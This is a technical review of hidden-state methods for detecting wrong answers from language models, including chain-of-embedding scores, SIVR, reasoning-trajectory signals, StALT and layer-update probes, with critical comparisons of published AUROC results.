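To explain why CoE-C is more stable than CoE-R, Wang and colleagues consider a wrong answer with one abnormally long step. Longer steps count as a sign of correctness, so this step could make the answer look right. They prove that lengthening one step by δ raises CoE-C by at most δ/L, because CoE-C treats each step as an arrow, and making one arrow longer by δ lengthens the total by at most δ. They state that CoE-R rises by exactly δ/L and conclude that CoE-C is more robust.

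The second half of the argument uses a version of CoE-R without scaling. In the actual formula, each length is divided by the direct distance, so the increase is

$$\Delta\,\text{CoE-R} = \frac{\delta}{L \cdot M_{\text{direct}}}$$

In the worked example, lengthening a step by 1 raises CoE-C by 0.50 and CoE-R by 0.22, which is the reverse of the order claimed in the proof. The claimed order would hold for the version of CoE-C in the appendix, which scales its lengths in the same way as CoE-R.

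Even if the formulas matched, the size of a score's increase would be a poor guide to how the score ranks answers, because rescaling the score changes the increase but not the order. A useful proof would have to compare each score's increase with its usual spread. The existing proof also concerns abnormal lengths, whereas CoE-R failed on Qwen1.5 7B because of the angle.

### The cost in time

Wang and colleagues timed the method for Llama 3 8B on GSM8K. Generating an answer took 12.59 seconds on average. Calculating the chain-of-embedding score took 0.0011 seconds, compared with 10.32 seconds for the softmax that methods based on output probabilities require.

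The published time for chain-of-embedding starts after the hidden states have been extracted. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state, so the method has to collect about 135,000 numbers for every token of the answer. A program can keep a running total for each layer instead of storing them all, and the extra work need not be large.

The figure for softmax, 82% of the time taken by the whole of generation, is far too high to represent a real disadvantage and suggests an inefficient program. A model that samples its tokens has to compute the softmax probabilities anyway. Greedy decoding can skip them because it needs only the largest logit, but computing them adds very little work. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so one softmax takes about 128,000 exponentials, while generating the token takes roughly 16 billion arithmetic operations.

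Perplexity, token entropy and chain-of-embedding therefore all add little time once the model has written its answer, so speed is little reason to prefer one over another. All three save time compared with methods that sample more answers, since generating five more one after another at this speed would take about a minute.

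## Independent tests of chain-of-embedding

*Learning Uncertainty from Sequential Internal Dispersion in Large Language Models* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested both chain-of-embedding scores on five newer models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. On every model, both scores had a lower average AUROC than token entropy. The table gives the averages for four of the models.

| Model | Maximum probability | Token entropy | CoE-R | CoE-C |
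|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.660 | 0.676 | 0.542 | 0.613 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.653 | 0.670 | 0.472 | 0.572 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.674 | 0.677 | 0.508 | 0.585 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.718 | 0.723 | 0.564 | 0.577 |

On the fifth, Ministral 8B, CoE-C averaged 0.523 and token entropy 0.660.

These averages cover twelve datasets. Seven are question-answering sets, the only ones shown in the main results. In the other five, the model judges whether a statement is true or false. Excluding those five does not change the ranking of the methods. On Llama 3.1 8B, CoE-R then scores 0.486, CoE-C 0.598 and token entropy 0.658.

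CoE-C beat token entropy in only 8 of the 60 combinations of model and dataset, compared with 27 of 28 combinations of model and subject area in the original tests. Three of the eight wins were on MMLU, where nearly every score was close to chance. Its better results include 0.751 on SciQ, a set of science questions, with Llama 3.2 3B, where token entropy scored 0.729. With Qwen3 4B, it scored 0.680 on medical questions, ahead of both token entropy and the trained method that Srey and colleagues propose. On MATH with Llama 3.1 8B, it scored 0.709, slightly below token entropy's 0.712.

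### Why a fixed direction fails

CoE-R treats long steps and small angles as evidence of a correct answer. Srey and colleagues plotted these two features for two models and found that right and wrong answers overlapped heavily and that the differences between them varied by model. A logistic regression trained on the same features, with answers labeled right or wrong, consistently had a higher AUROC than the fixed scores. The features therefore contain some information about correctness, but a formula with fixed signs often does not use it correctly.

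For Qwen3 4B, CoE-R had an AUROC of 0.272 on SciQ, so it usually ranked wrong answers above right ones. Reversing the scores would give 0.728, slightly better than token entropy's 0.704. But the same model had a CoE-R AUROC of 0.627 on medical questions and 0.639 on everyday reasoning, and reversing the scores would put both well below chance. Finding the right direction once for each model is not enough, because the direction also depends on the questions.

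Srey and colleagues also show pairs of answers with identical CoE-C scores but visibly different paths through the layers. Such pairs are easy to produce because CoE-C adds up its arrows without regard to order, so a path with its long steps in the early layers scores the same as one with those steps in the late layers. Any single-number score will be the same for some different paths, and this is a problem only if the differences between them are related to correctness. The logistic regression is better evidence, since it shows that even the two average features contained information that the fixed scores did not use.

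### SIVR: measuring spread instead of steps

Their replacement is called Sequential Internal Variance Representation, or SIVR. It starts from a looser assumption, that uncertainty is related to how widely a token's hidden states spread across the layers, and lets a trained network work out the relation. For each token t it calculates a generalised variance and a circular variance:

$$v_t = \log\det\left(\Sigma_t + \alpha I\right), \qquad c_t = 1 - \left\lVert \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{\ell=0}^{L}\frac{h_t^{(\ell)}}{\lVert h_t^{(\ell)}\rVert}\right\rVert$$

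The matrix $\Sigma_t$ is the covariance of the token's L + 1 hidden states, and α is a small constant. The generalised variance, $v_t$, grows with the volume the states occupy. EigenScore uses a similar determinant to compare several answers instead of the layers of one token.

The circular variance, $c_t$, ignores length and measures only how much the directions differ. It is 0 if all the states point the same way. In the earlier example with states (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2), the directions are 0°, 45° and 90°, and the circular variance is 0.20. It depends on the average cosine similarity $S_t$ over all pairs of layers:

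$$c_t = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{1 + L\,S_t}{L+1}}$$

Chain-of-embedding compares only neighbouring layers, whereas SIVR uses two variances that don't depend on the order of the layers. SIVR therefore doesn't treat the layers as a path.

The third feature is token entropy. SIVR combines the three with a compressed version of the token's hidden states and passes the whole sequence of tokens to a small transformer, which estimates the probability that the answer is wrong. Reading every token can reveal an error that an average would hide. In the sentence "Praia is a city in Portugal, not a country", the generalised variance starts high, settles, and then jumps at "Portugal". (Praia is the capital of Cape Verde.)

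SIVR needs labeled data. Srey and colleagues trained it on 80% of each dataset and tested it on the rest, although they report satisfactory results with only 128 training examples. Its average AUROC ranged from 0.754 to 0.809 across the five models. On the three models in the main comparison, it averaged 0.795, compared with 0.764 for the next-best method, a detector trained on attention weights and token probabilities. With Llama 3.2 3B, SIVR took 0.26 seconds per trivia question, while semantic entropy took 5.20 seconds.

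An ablation shows where the accuracy comes from. The figures are average AUROCs over the twelve datasets.

| Input to the trained network | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalised and circular variance | 0.771 | 0.740 | 0.713 |
| The two variances and token entropy | 0.777 | 0.753 | 0.763 |
| Hidden states alone | 0.781 | 0.788 | 0.755 |
| Full SIVR | 0.795 | 0.809 | 0.781 |

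Three numbers per token do nearly as well as hidden states with thousands of coordinates, and slightly better on Ministral. Using both together improves the AUROC by 0.014 to 0.026 over the hidden states alone.

The three features are more useful when a classifier is tested on new kinds of questions. Srey and colleagues trained classifiers for Ministral on one of the seven question sets and tested them on the others. The average AUROC fell to 0.494 with hidden states alone, 0.587 with full SIVR and 0.606 with only the three features, so including the hidden states made SIVR worse. Token entropy, which needs no training, averages 0.644 for Ministral on the same seven sets, so someone without marked answers to similar questions would have done better with it than with any of these classifiers.

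SIVR also misses some short wrong answers. A model answered *The Mikado* when asked which Gilbert and Sullivan operetta is subtitled "The Witch's Curse". The correct answer is *Ruddigore*, but SIVR put the probability of an error at only 0.25. It assigned an error probability of 0.92 to a correct answer about adrenal hormones, apparently because of the technical vocabulary.

### Other re-tests

Other researchers have used chain-of-embedding as a baseline, usually when testing a method of their own. Their results are mixed, and some are more favorable to it. When Yu and colleagues tested STEP on multiple-choice questions, CoE-C beat token entropy in six of eight combinations of model and question set, and CoE-R did so in five. Neither score was strong. CoE-C ranged from 0.512 to 0.649 and CoE-R from 0.542 to 0.644, while token entropy ranged from 0.485 to 0.588.

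Llama 3 8B, one of the models Yu and colleagues tested, also appears in the original paper by Wang and colleagues. For this model on CommonsenseQA, CoE-C had an AUROC of 0.512 in the re-test, exactly the figure implied by the original averages.

*Beyond Scalars* covers four models and six question sets, and reports one AUROC for chain-of-embedding in each of the 24 cases. These range from 0.381, for Llama 3.1 8B on graduate-level science, to 0.750, for Qwen3 4B on MATH. Chain-of-embedding beat token entropy in 16 cases. Some of the test sets may have been very small. For Qwen3 4B on TheoremQA, the AUROCs of all seven baselines are multiples of 1/110, as they would be with ten right answers and eleven wrong ones. With so few answers, chance alone could easily move an AUROC by 0.1.

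*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2025) applied the scores to single reasoning steps by Llama 3.1 8B. This is a harder test than the method was designed for, because a step contains far fewer tokens than a complete solution.

| Steps from | Token entropy | CoE-R | CoE-C | Trained linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical expressions | 0.536 | 0.532 | 0.510 | 0.529 |
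| Synthetic arithmetic | 0.600 | 0.585 | 0.694 | 0.542 |
| GSM8K | 0.567 | 0.524 | 0.536 | 0.559 |

CoE-C did well only on arithmetic, and even there the overall level of the logits did better, with an AUROC of 0.765. The probe, trained on the average hidden state of each step, did no better than the label-free scores, so the task seems hard for any method that relies on averaged hidden states. Only 0.2% of the steps in the logical expressions were wrong, which also makes those AUROCs imprecise.

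*Beyond Speedup* copies its chain-of-embedding figures from the original paper, so its comparison is not a re-test. It also seems to have copied the wrong figures. Those it lists under MATH match the original averages for GSM8K and MATH together, and those under TheoremQA match the averages for CommonsenseQA and TheoremQA together.

The paper's own variant tracks how the cached attention data changes from token to token instead of from layer to layer. With Qwen2 7B, it scored 0.769 to 0.889. But maximum probability scored 0.124 on MATH and 0.049 on TheoremQA, so reversing its ranking would give 0.876 and 0.951, better than both versions of the new method on both question sets. Such extreme values suggest something unusual in the outputs. If many wrong answers repeated the same text over and over, for example, they would be highly predictable and easy to detect by almost any measure.

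### Why the results disagree

Answer length explains part of the disagreement. Wang and colleagues had the models write out their reasoning on every question, which dilutes token entropy. Srey and colleagues asked for only the final answer on two of their question sets. Grouping their datasets by task gives these average AUROCs over the five models:

| Task | Token entropy | CoE-C |
|---|---|---|
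| Questions with a short answer (two sets) | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| True-or-false statements (five sets) | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Questions with written reasoning (five sets) | 0.61 | 0.54 |

Token entropy still outperforms chain-of-embedding when the model reasons before answering a question, though by the smallest margin. Longer answers alone therefore do not restore chain-of-embedding's original advantage.

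The changes of direction show that the choice of model matters too, but results can differ widely even for the same model. For Llama 3.1 8B on MATH, token entropy scored 0.712 in Srey and colleagues' tests and 0.582 in *Beyond Scalars*. Differences in prompts, question sampling and marking rules can all cause such a gap. Whether chain-of-embedding beats token entropy therefore depends as much on token entropy's score in a given test as on chain-of-embedding's.

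The marking in Srey and colleagues' tests is a particular concern for two kinds of question. On trivia and SciQ, an answer counted as right if its word overlap with the reference was high enough, a rule that can reject a correct answer for containing extra words. On MMLU, nearly every method was close to chance, including most of the trained ones, so there may have been a more basic fault.

Srey and colleagues also report the area under the precision–recall curve, which for an uninformative score roughly equals the share of answers marked wrong. On MMLU, this area was about 0.70 to 0.76 for most scores on all five models, though a model with 14 billion parameters should make far fewer mistakes than one with 3 billion. Marking answers to four-option questions against a randomly shuffled key would make 75% of them wrong, so the key may have been mismatched with the questions. This would pull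 every method's average towards 0.5 but would not explain why chain-of-embedding did worse.

Developers of rival methods ran all these comparisons and had little reason to tune chain-of-embedding. Differences in the formula may also have affected the results, since the original paper contains two versions of CoE-C. *CoT-Kinetics* (Bi, Yan and colleagues, 2025) proposes an extension of the layer-by-layer approach for models trained to reason at length.

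### Checking drafted text during generation

Kingetsu, Yokoo and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, use CoE-C to decide which text a model should keep as it writes. They build on speculative decoding, a way to speed up generation in which a program drafts several tokens ahead and a model then checks them together. The usual check compares probabilities, so it can accept text that is likely but wrong. Kingetsu and colleagues add a check on the hidden states, with the same model drafting and checking:

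1. The model drafts four possible continuations of ten tokens each.
2. For every continuation, the method calculates CoE-C for the first token, the first two tokens, and so on up to all ten. It uses the version that divides each step length by the direct distance.
3. It combines these scores into a weighted average, in which longer stretches count for more.
4. It keeps the longest stretch whose average is above a threshold, and the model continues from there.

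The researchers used 50 prompts without marked answers to set the threshold so that about 80% of the scores on those prompts would pass. This controls how much text the method accepts but does not test whether the accepted text is correct. Without averaging over tokens, a few numerals and symbols dominated the score, and the method rejected every draft and stalled.

With Qwen3 8B, the method correctly answered 98% of 100 GSM8K problems, 92% of 100 MATH-500 problems and 61% of 100 graduate-level science questions. It beat a majority vote over four complete solutions by 0.8, 0.5 and 2.7 percentage points, respectively. The first two gains are each less than one problem. On the harder AIME competition problems, the vote scored higher, with 80.3% against 77.8% for 2024 and 72.8% against 70.7% for 2025.

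The clearer benefit is speed, with generation 2.6 to 7.9 times faster than with the vote across the GSM8K, MATH-500 and science tests. The checks took about 12% as long as the drafting. It is still unclear from these results how well CoE-C recognises errors, because the procedure also explores four continuations at each stage, which could help even with a weak score.

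## Movement of hidden states during long reasoning

Chain-of-embedding averages the hidden states over a whole answer, which discards the order of the tokens. A model trained to reason may write thousands of tokens before it answers, and its hidden states may change in informative ways as it writes. *Tracing the Traces* (Vilas, Yousefi et al., 2025) tracks these changes along the reasoning trace at one layer, whereas chain-of-embedding tracks changes from layer to layer.

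### Net, cumulative and aligned change

The method cuts a trace into N segments of 500 tokens and averages the hidden states within each segment, separately for every layer. Let $s_\ell^{(n)}$ be the average for segment n at layer ℓ. The overall movement and the movement from one segment to the next are

$$u_\ell = s_\ell^{(N)} - s_\ell^{(1)}, \qquad v_\ell^{(n)} = s_\ell^{(n)} - s_\ell^{(n-1)}$$

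Three scores summarise the path, each averaged over the L layers:

$$\text{Net} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell}\frac{\lVert u_\ell\rVert}{N}, \qquad \text{Cumulative} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell}\sum_{n=2}^{N}\lVert v_\ell^{(n)}\rVert$$

$$\text{Aligned} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell}\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n=2}^{N}\cos\left(v_\ell^{(n)}, u_\ell\right)$$

Net change is the distance from start to end, divided by the number of segments. Cumulative change is the full length of the path. Aligned change is the average cosine between each step and the overall movement, so it is 1 for a straight path and lower for a path with detours.

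Here are two paths with four segments each, at a single layer:

| Path | Net | Cumulative | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct: (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 0), (3, 0) | 0.75 | 3 | 1.00 |
| Wandering: (0, 0), (0, 3), (3, 3), (3, 0) | 0.75 | 9 | 0.33 |

Both paths have the same endpoints, so they have the same net change, but the wandering path is three times as long. Vilas and colleagues found that traces with correct answers tended to have more net change, less cumulative change and more aligned change.

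### Tests on three reasoning models

The tests used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, Phi-4-reasoning-plus and Qwen3-14B. The questions came from GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions), AIME 2025 (30 competition mathematics problems) and a set of 180 route-planning problems, in which the model looks for the shortest tour of 6 to 13 points. Each model wrote five traces per problem. The table gives the range of AUROCs over the three models and the mean over all nine combinations of model and question set. The cross-layer rows show the two features that chain-of-embedding uses, computed for each segment and averaged.

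| Signal | GPQA | AIME 2025 | Route planning | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net change | 0.67–0.74 | 0.76–0.92 | 0.63–0.64 | 0.71 |
| Cumulative change | 0.66–0.74 | 0.70–0.95 | 0.69–0.79 | 0.74 |
| Aligned change | 0.64–0.74 | 0.76–0.91 | 0.66–0.73 | 0.73 |
| Cross-layer magnitude | 0.56–0.73 | 0.30–0.80 | 0.39–0.77 | 0.58 |
| Cross-layer angle | 0.39–0.66 | 0.69–0.88 | 0.73–0.74 | 0.67 |
| Entropy | 0.23–0.51 | 0.29–0.49 | 0.37–0.59 | 0.44 |

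The new signals stayed above chance everywhere, while the direction of the cross-layer magnitude signal differed between models. The cross-layer angle was competitive on mathematics and route planning, and failed mainly on GPQA. For Phi-4, the published AUROCs and correlations with correctness are identical for net and aligned change on two of the three question sets, probably because of a copying error.

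The comparison with entropy is weak because Vilas and colleagues measured the entropy of only one token, the first after the words "Final Answer:", which they added at the end of the trace. That token may be a space or a bracket, and in route planning it may be only the first of many stops. Sampling complete answers at the end of the trace, as Cochran did, is a fairer test of entropy.

The entropy scores also seem to have the wrong sign. For Phi-4 on GPQA, entropy has a correlation of −0.32 with correctness and an AUROC of 0.23, which makes sense only if high entropy was counted as confidence. Reversing the score gives an AUROC of 0.77, better than any of the three new signals on those questions. It would also raise entropy's mean AUROC from 0.44 to 0.56, still well below the means of the new signals.

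### Choosing among sampled answers

Vilas and colleagues also used the signals to save computation. The model writes up to five answers, one after another, and the system accepts the first whose score passes a threshold. If none passes, it takes a majority vote. Compared with always voting over five answers, this used 48% fewer tokens on average and raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points. The team needed marked answers to set the threshold, and took them from 30% of the questions.

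The largest gain in accuracy, 14.1 points, came from Qwen3 on AIME. On the same 30 problems, taking the shortest of the five answers gained 10 points, which is only three problems. Over all nine combinations, that rule lost 1.4 points on average.

It is hard to tell how much of the saving depends on the signals, because any rule that usually accepts the first answer saves most of the tokens. With the DeepSeek model on route planning, the net-change rule accepted an answer early on 99% of the problems. A useful baseline would stop at random after the same average number of answers, but the team compared its rule only with the majority vote and the shortest answer.

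In a second experiment, the model started five traces in parallel. After 2,000 tokens, a classifier trained on net and cumulative change in the hidden states chose one trace to finish. This used 61% fewer tokens than completing all five and was about 2 points more accurate than the vote.

### Wandering over time and detours across layers

Wang and colleagues linked correct answers to less direct paths across the layers, whereas Vilas and colleagues linked them to less wandering over time. Both findings can be true because the two paths are independent. The hidden states can be arranged in a grid with a row for each layer and a column for each segment of text. Chain-of-embedding runs down the columns and measures how much the layers change a vector. The signals of Vilas and colleagues run along the rows and measure how much the average state differs between earlier and later text.

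Suppose every segment of a reasoning trace has the state (1, 0) at one layer and (1, 3) at the next. The trace moves by 3 between layers and by zero over time. Suppose a second trace has the states (1, 0) and (1, 0.5) at those layers in its first segment, and (4, 0) and (4, 0.5) in its next. It moves by only 0.5 between layers but by 3 over time. A correct answer could combine a long path across layers with a short path over time, or the reverse.

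This removes the contradiction but doesn't confirm either finding. The link between detours across layers and correctness did not hold for several models, and cross-layer magnitude scored only 0.30 for Qwen3 on AIME.

### Combining time and layers

Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, measure both kinds of movement at every token. For token t and layer ℓ, they calculate

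$$\Delta_{\text{time}}[t,\ell] = \lVert h_t^{(\ell)} - h_{t-1}^{(\ell)}\rVert, \qquad \Delta_{\text{layer}}[t,\ell] = \lVert h_t^{(\ell)} - h_t^{(\ell-1)}\rVert$$

Their score, StALT, is the average movement over time, with more weight on the layers that change the token most:

$$\text{StALT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} W[t,\ell]\,\Delta_{\text{time}}[t,\ell], \qquad W[t,\ell] = \frac{e^{\Delta_{\text{layer}}[t,\ell]}}{\sum_k e^{\Delta_{\text{layer}}[t,k]}}$$

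If two layers change a token by 2 and 5, their weights are 0.05 and 0.95. If the movements over time at those layers are 1 and 4, the token contributes 3.86, while a plain average would give 2.5.

In reasoning models, a higher StALT usually went with a correct answer. This can be true even though correct traces have less cumulative change, because StALT is an average per token and cumulative change is a sum. For example, a correct trace with nine steps of length 1.2 moves more per step than a wrong one with nineteen steps of length 1, but less in total (10.8 versus 19). The two methods also measure movement on different scales. StALT compares neighbouring tokens, while cumulative change compares 500-token averages.

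Furuya and Tanimura tested five reasoning models with 1.7 to 20 billion parameters. Averaging their AUROCs over these models gives:

| Score | MATH-500 | GSM8K | GPQA | MMLU-Pro, STEM | MMLU-Pro, non-STEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens (fewer is better) | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Token entropy | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| CoE-R | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
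| CoE-C | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Movement over time, unweighted | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| StALT | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

StALT predicted correctness better than token entropy and both chain-of-embedding scores on all five question sets, but token count did at least as well as StALT on every set. StALT slightly outperformed token count in the three Qwen3 models, the family in which Furuya and Tanimura first noticed the pattern. With Qwen3-4B on MATH-500, StALT still predicted correctness among traces of similar length, so it isn't only a measure of length. Furuya and Tanimura report that check only for this model and question set.

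They interpret StALT as a sign of internal reasoning, partly because it rose when they switched on Qwen3-4B's thinking mode for mathematics problems. On GPQA, switching on thinking mode lowered StALT, even though accuracy rose substantially. They suggest that recalling facts dilutes the signal on GPQA. If so, a change in StALT can't be interpreted as a change in reasoning without knowing what kind of question the model is answering.

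### Why long traces look indirect

All three of Vilas and colleagues' signals can depend on trace length, but they don't report an AUROC for length itself. Suppose a path consists of perpendicular steps of length 1, so that it has no overall direction. With nine steps, the net change is 0.30, the cumulative change is 9 and the aligned change is 0.33. With 36 steps, the figures are 0.16, 36 and 0.17. The longer path looks worse on every measure, although the steps follow the same pattern in both cases. Vilas and colleagues divided net change by the number of segments to control for length, but in this example the division makes net change fall as the path gets longer. If wrong answers tend to follow longer traces, the signals could predict errors through length alone.

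*Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo, 2026) shows that correcting for trace length can reverse the correlation between a problem's difficulty and the directness of the hidden states' path. Directness is the distance from the start of the path to its end, divided by the path's length. It equals aligned change when all the steps are equally long. On competitive programming problems, six reasoning models had a median correlation of −0.73 between difficulty and directness, so harder problems seemed to produce more wandering. After the directness predicted by a regression on trace length was subtracted, the median correlation became +0.41, meaning that traces on harder problems were more direct for their length. The corrected correlation was much weaker in mathematics, at +0.05. These results concern the difficulty of problems, not the correctness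 of answers.

In *Geometry of Divergence*, Liang, Yu and colleagues (2026) recorded one hidden state per user turn in dialogues between a user and an AI agent. The path of these states reversed direction more often in failed dialogues. Failed dialogues were also longer, but the measure compares each step only with the one before, which makes it less sensitive to length than a comparison with the whole path.

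### Question difficulty as a confounder

A signal can also predict correctness by tracking how hard the questions are, without any information about how a particular attempt is going. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model answers two questions ten times each, getting nine answers right on the first question and one on the second. A score assigns 1 to every answer to the first question and 0 to every answer to the second. Its AUROC is 0.9 over all twenty answers, but 0.5 within each question, because all answers to the same question have the same score.

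Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, writes the general relation as

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

where λ is the share of right–wrong pairs in which both answers belong to the same question. With equally many answers per question, λ can be at most one divided by the number of questions. For the pooled AUROCs of Vilas and colleagues, that is 3% on AIME and 0.5% on GPQA. Their AUROCs therefore contain almost no information about whether the signals can tell a good trace from a bad one on the same problem.

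Problem difficulty alone can produce a high AUROC. Bulut scored 192,315 answers by DeepSeek-R1 according to how often the model's other attempts at the same problem were right. This score had an AUROC of 0.873, although it uses nothing from the answer's own trace. Bulut then rebuilt a published type of probe that reads the hidden states of the first four tokens of a trace. Its AUROC was 0.849 over all problems, but only 0.496 among attempts at the same problem, measured on 22 mathematics problems with 256 attempts each. A probe trained to compare attempts at the same problem reached at most 0.556.

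In *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) found a similar drop with probes that read later parts of the trace. They sampled 32 traces per question from four models. The average AUROC fell from 0.68 to 0.55 on GSM8K, from 0.66 to 0.51 on MATH-500 and from 0.72 to 0.52 on a set of logic puzzles. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports a probe that performed well above chance within questions, but counting how often each answer appeared among the samples worked about as well.

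This is also a reason for caution about early signals. In *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning* (2026), the shape of the hidden-state path predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.88 after a fifth of the answer. That signal may reflect the difficulty of the question, which could be detectable from the start. The study had three answers per question, too few to test reliably whether the signal separates correct from incorrect answers to the same question.

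Entropy has the same weakness. Zhou and colleagues tested four measures of token certainty, including entropy, on five reasoning models. All four were better at identifying questions that a model tends to get right than at telling right answers from wrong ones on the same question. For four of the five models, entropy was near or below chance at the second task. Information about difficulty appeared early in the trace, while the weaker information about correctness appeared mostly near the end.

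A signal of difficulty can help a system decide which questions to pass to a person, but not choose among several answers to the same question. The trace-selection experiment of Vilas and colleagues is therefore better evidence for their signals than their AUROCs are, because it used the classifier to choose between attempts at the same problem. However, the gains on AIME amount to one or two problems per model.

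### A looped model before it answers

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) tests how much hidden states add once difficulty and simple features are known. The study uses Ouro-RLTT, a looped model with 2.6 billion parameters that passes each token through the same 48 layers four times, so every layer has four hidden states per token. Kirin trained a linear probe on states from three layers and all four loops, averaged over the prompt and the start of the reasoning. The probe therefore receives states from different stages of the computation, but no explicit measure of movement.

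The questions are synthetic logic problems that ask whether a statement is true, false or unknown. Kirin cut each trace after 48 tokens and kept only those that had not yet stated an answer, so that the probe could not simply read it. On the first set of questions, the probe had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token log-probabilities.

Kirin then generated 1,164 harder questions and gave the baseline six facts about each, such as the prompt's length and the number of steps in the proof. Another test used GSM8K, with a cut after 96 tokens. The last column shows how often the probe ranked the right answer above a wrong one to the same question.

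| Questions | Baseline | Hidden states | Both | Same question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, first set (log-probabilities only) | 0.515 | 0.758 | 0.758 | 68% |
| Logic, second set (with question features) | 0.681 | 0.683 | 0.734 | 71% |
| GSM8K (with question features) | 0.620 | 0.632 | 0.678 | 53% |

With question features in the baseline, the hidden states added 0.053 on the second logic set and 0.059 on GSM8K, but both 95% intervals include zero. Bulut's preregistered test on mathematics problems also found no clear gain. Its baseline used only the question and the model's identity, and adding fifteen early signals, including entropy and the geometry of the hidden states, raised the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.85. The test had only 17 problems, so the interval for the gain, from −0.05 to 0.17, allows for a moderate benefit.

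The comparisons between answers to the same logic question are the clearest sign that hidden states contain information about more than a question's difficulty. On held-out questions from the second set, the probe ranked the right answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs, compared with 52% for the baseline. But most of this signal is related to timing. In 78% of all 237 pairs from that set, the wrong answer came earlier in the text than the right one. The probe scored 76% on those pairs and 52% on the rest, so it may mainly detect that the model is about to answer too soon. The 53% result on GSM8K was indistinguishable from chance, and a test on a second version of Ouro was also inconclusive.

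Much of the same information was visible in the text. A simple classifier that used only the words of the prompt and the first 48 tokens ranked 75% of the held-out pairs correctly, about the same as the probe. Once the model had finished four answers to a question, adding the early probe to a baseline that included the agreement between those answers did not measurably improve the decision to withhold an answer. The probe's remaining advantage is that it is available sooner.

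## A probe on the path of layer updates

Reasoning traces differ in length and wording, which makes it hard to tell what a hidden-state signal measures. In work presented at ICML 2026, Eusebi and colleagues avoid this problem by having models answer four-option questions with a single letter. Their method tracks what each layer adds to the hidden state at the token from which the model predicts the letter. A small classifier, trained on answers marked right or wrong, uses the path of these updates to estimate whether the letter is wrong.

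Of the two vectors that each layer adds to a token's hidden state, the method uses only the one from the feed-forward part, also called the MLP block. Call this vector at layer ℓ the update $u_\ell$. The path is the running sum of the updates:

$$s_\ell = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} u_k, \qquad \ell = 1, \dots, L$$

The endpoint, $s_L$, is the sum of the MLP blocks' updates. Unlike the model's final hidden state, it leaves out the starting vector and everything attention added. Attention still affects the path indirectly, since each MLP block works on a state that attention has already changed. Chain-of-embedding instead follows the complete hidden state, averaged over all the tokens of the answer.

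### Four groups of features

Eusebi and colleagues describe the path with eleven features, each with a value at every layer. The features fall into four groups: where along the layers the updates are large, how the path turns locally, how well it agrees with its endpoint, and how efficient it is. One feature from each group, in that order, can be written as:

$$\text{path fraction} = \frac{\sum_{k\le\ell}\lVert u_k\rVert}{\sum_{k\le L}\lVert u_k\rVert}, \qquad \text{consecutive cosine} = \cos(u_\ell, u_{\ell-1})$$

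$$\text{direction to final} = \cos(s_\ell, s_L), \qquad \text{coherence} = \frac{\lVert s_\ell\rVert}{\sum_{k\le\ell}\lVert u_k\rVert}$$

Suppose a model has three layers, with updates (3, 0), (0, 4) and (0, 4). The path runs from the origin through (3, 0) and (3, 4) to (3, 8).

| Feature | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path fraction | 0.27 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Consecutive cosine | – | 0 | 1.00 |
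| Direction to final | 0.35 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Coherence | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.78 |

The path turns 90 degrees at the second layer and then continues straight. By then it already points almost exactly towards its endpoint, though more than a third of its length remains. Doubling every update would not change any of these values.

### The sparse linear probe

The classifier is a logistic regression. It takes the path features $\varphi_j$, the maximum softmax probability p, and the product of p with each feature:

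$$P(\text{wrong}) = \sigma\Bigl(b + a\,p + \sum_j (w_j + v_j\,p)\,\varphi_j\Bigr)$$

The function σ converts any number into a probability, and training sets the coefficients a, b, $w_j$ and $v_j$. The products let a feature's effect depend on the level of confidence. For example, if $w_j$ is 0.5 and $v_j$ is −1, the feature raises the estimated chance of error when p is 0.3 and lowers it when p is 0.9. A penalty during training pushes many coefficients to exactly zero, which makes the probe sparse.

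The probe takes eleven scalar features per layer, although Eusebi and colleagues describe the whole input as eleven scalar features. For Qwen2.5-14B, which has 48 layers, this makes 528 values, far fewer than the roughly 246,000 coordinates in the same layers' hidden states.

The training gives right and wrong answers equal total weight, so the probe's outputs need correcting before anyone can use them as probabilities of error. For example, if 5% of a model's answers are wrong, an output of 0.5 corresponds to an actual error rate of about 5%. The weighting matters little for ranking answers.

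### Results for nine models and five tasks

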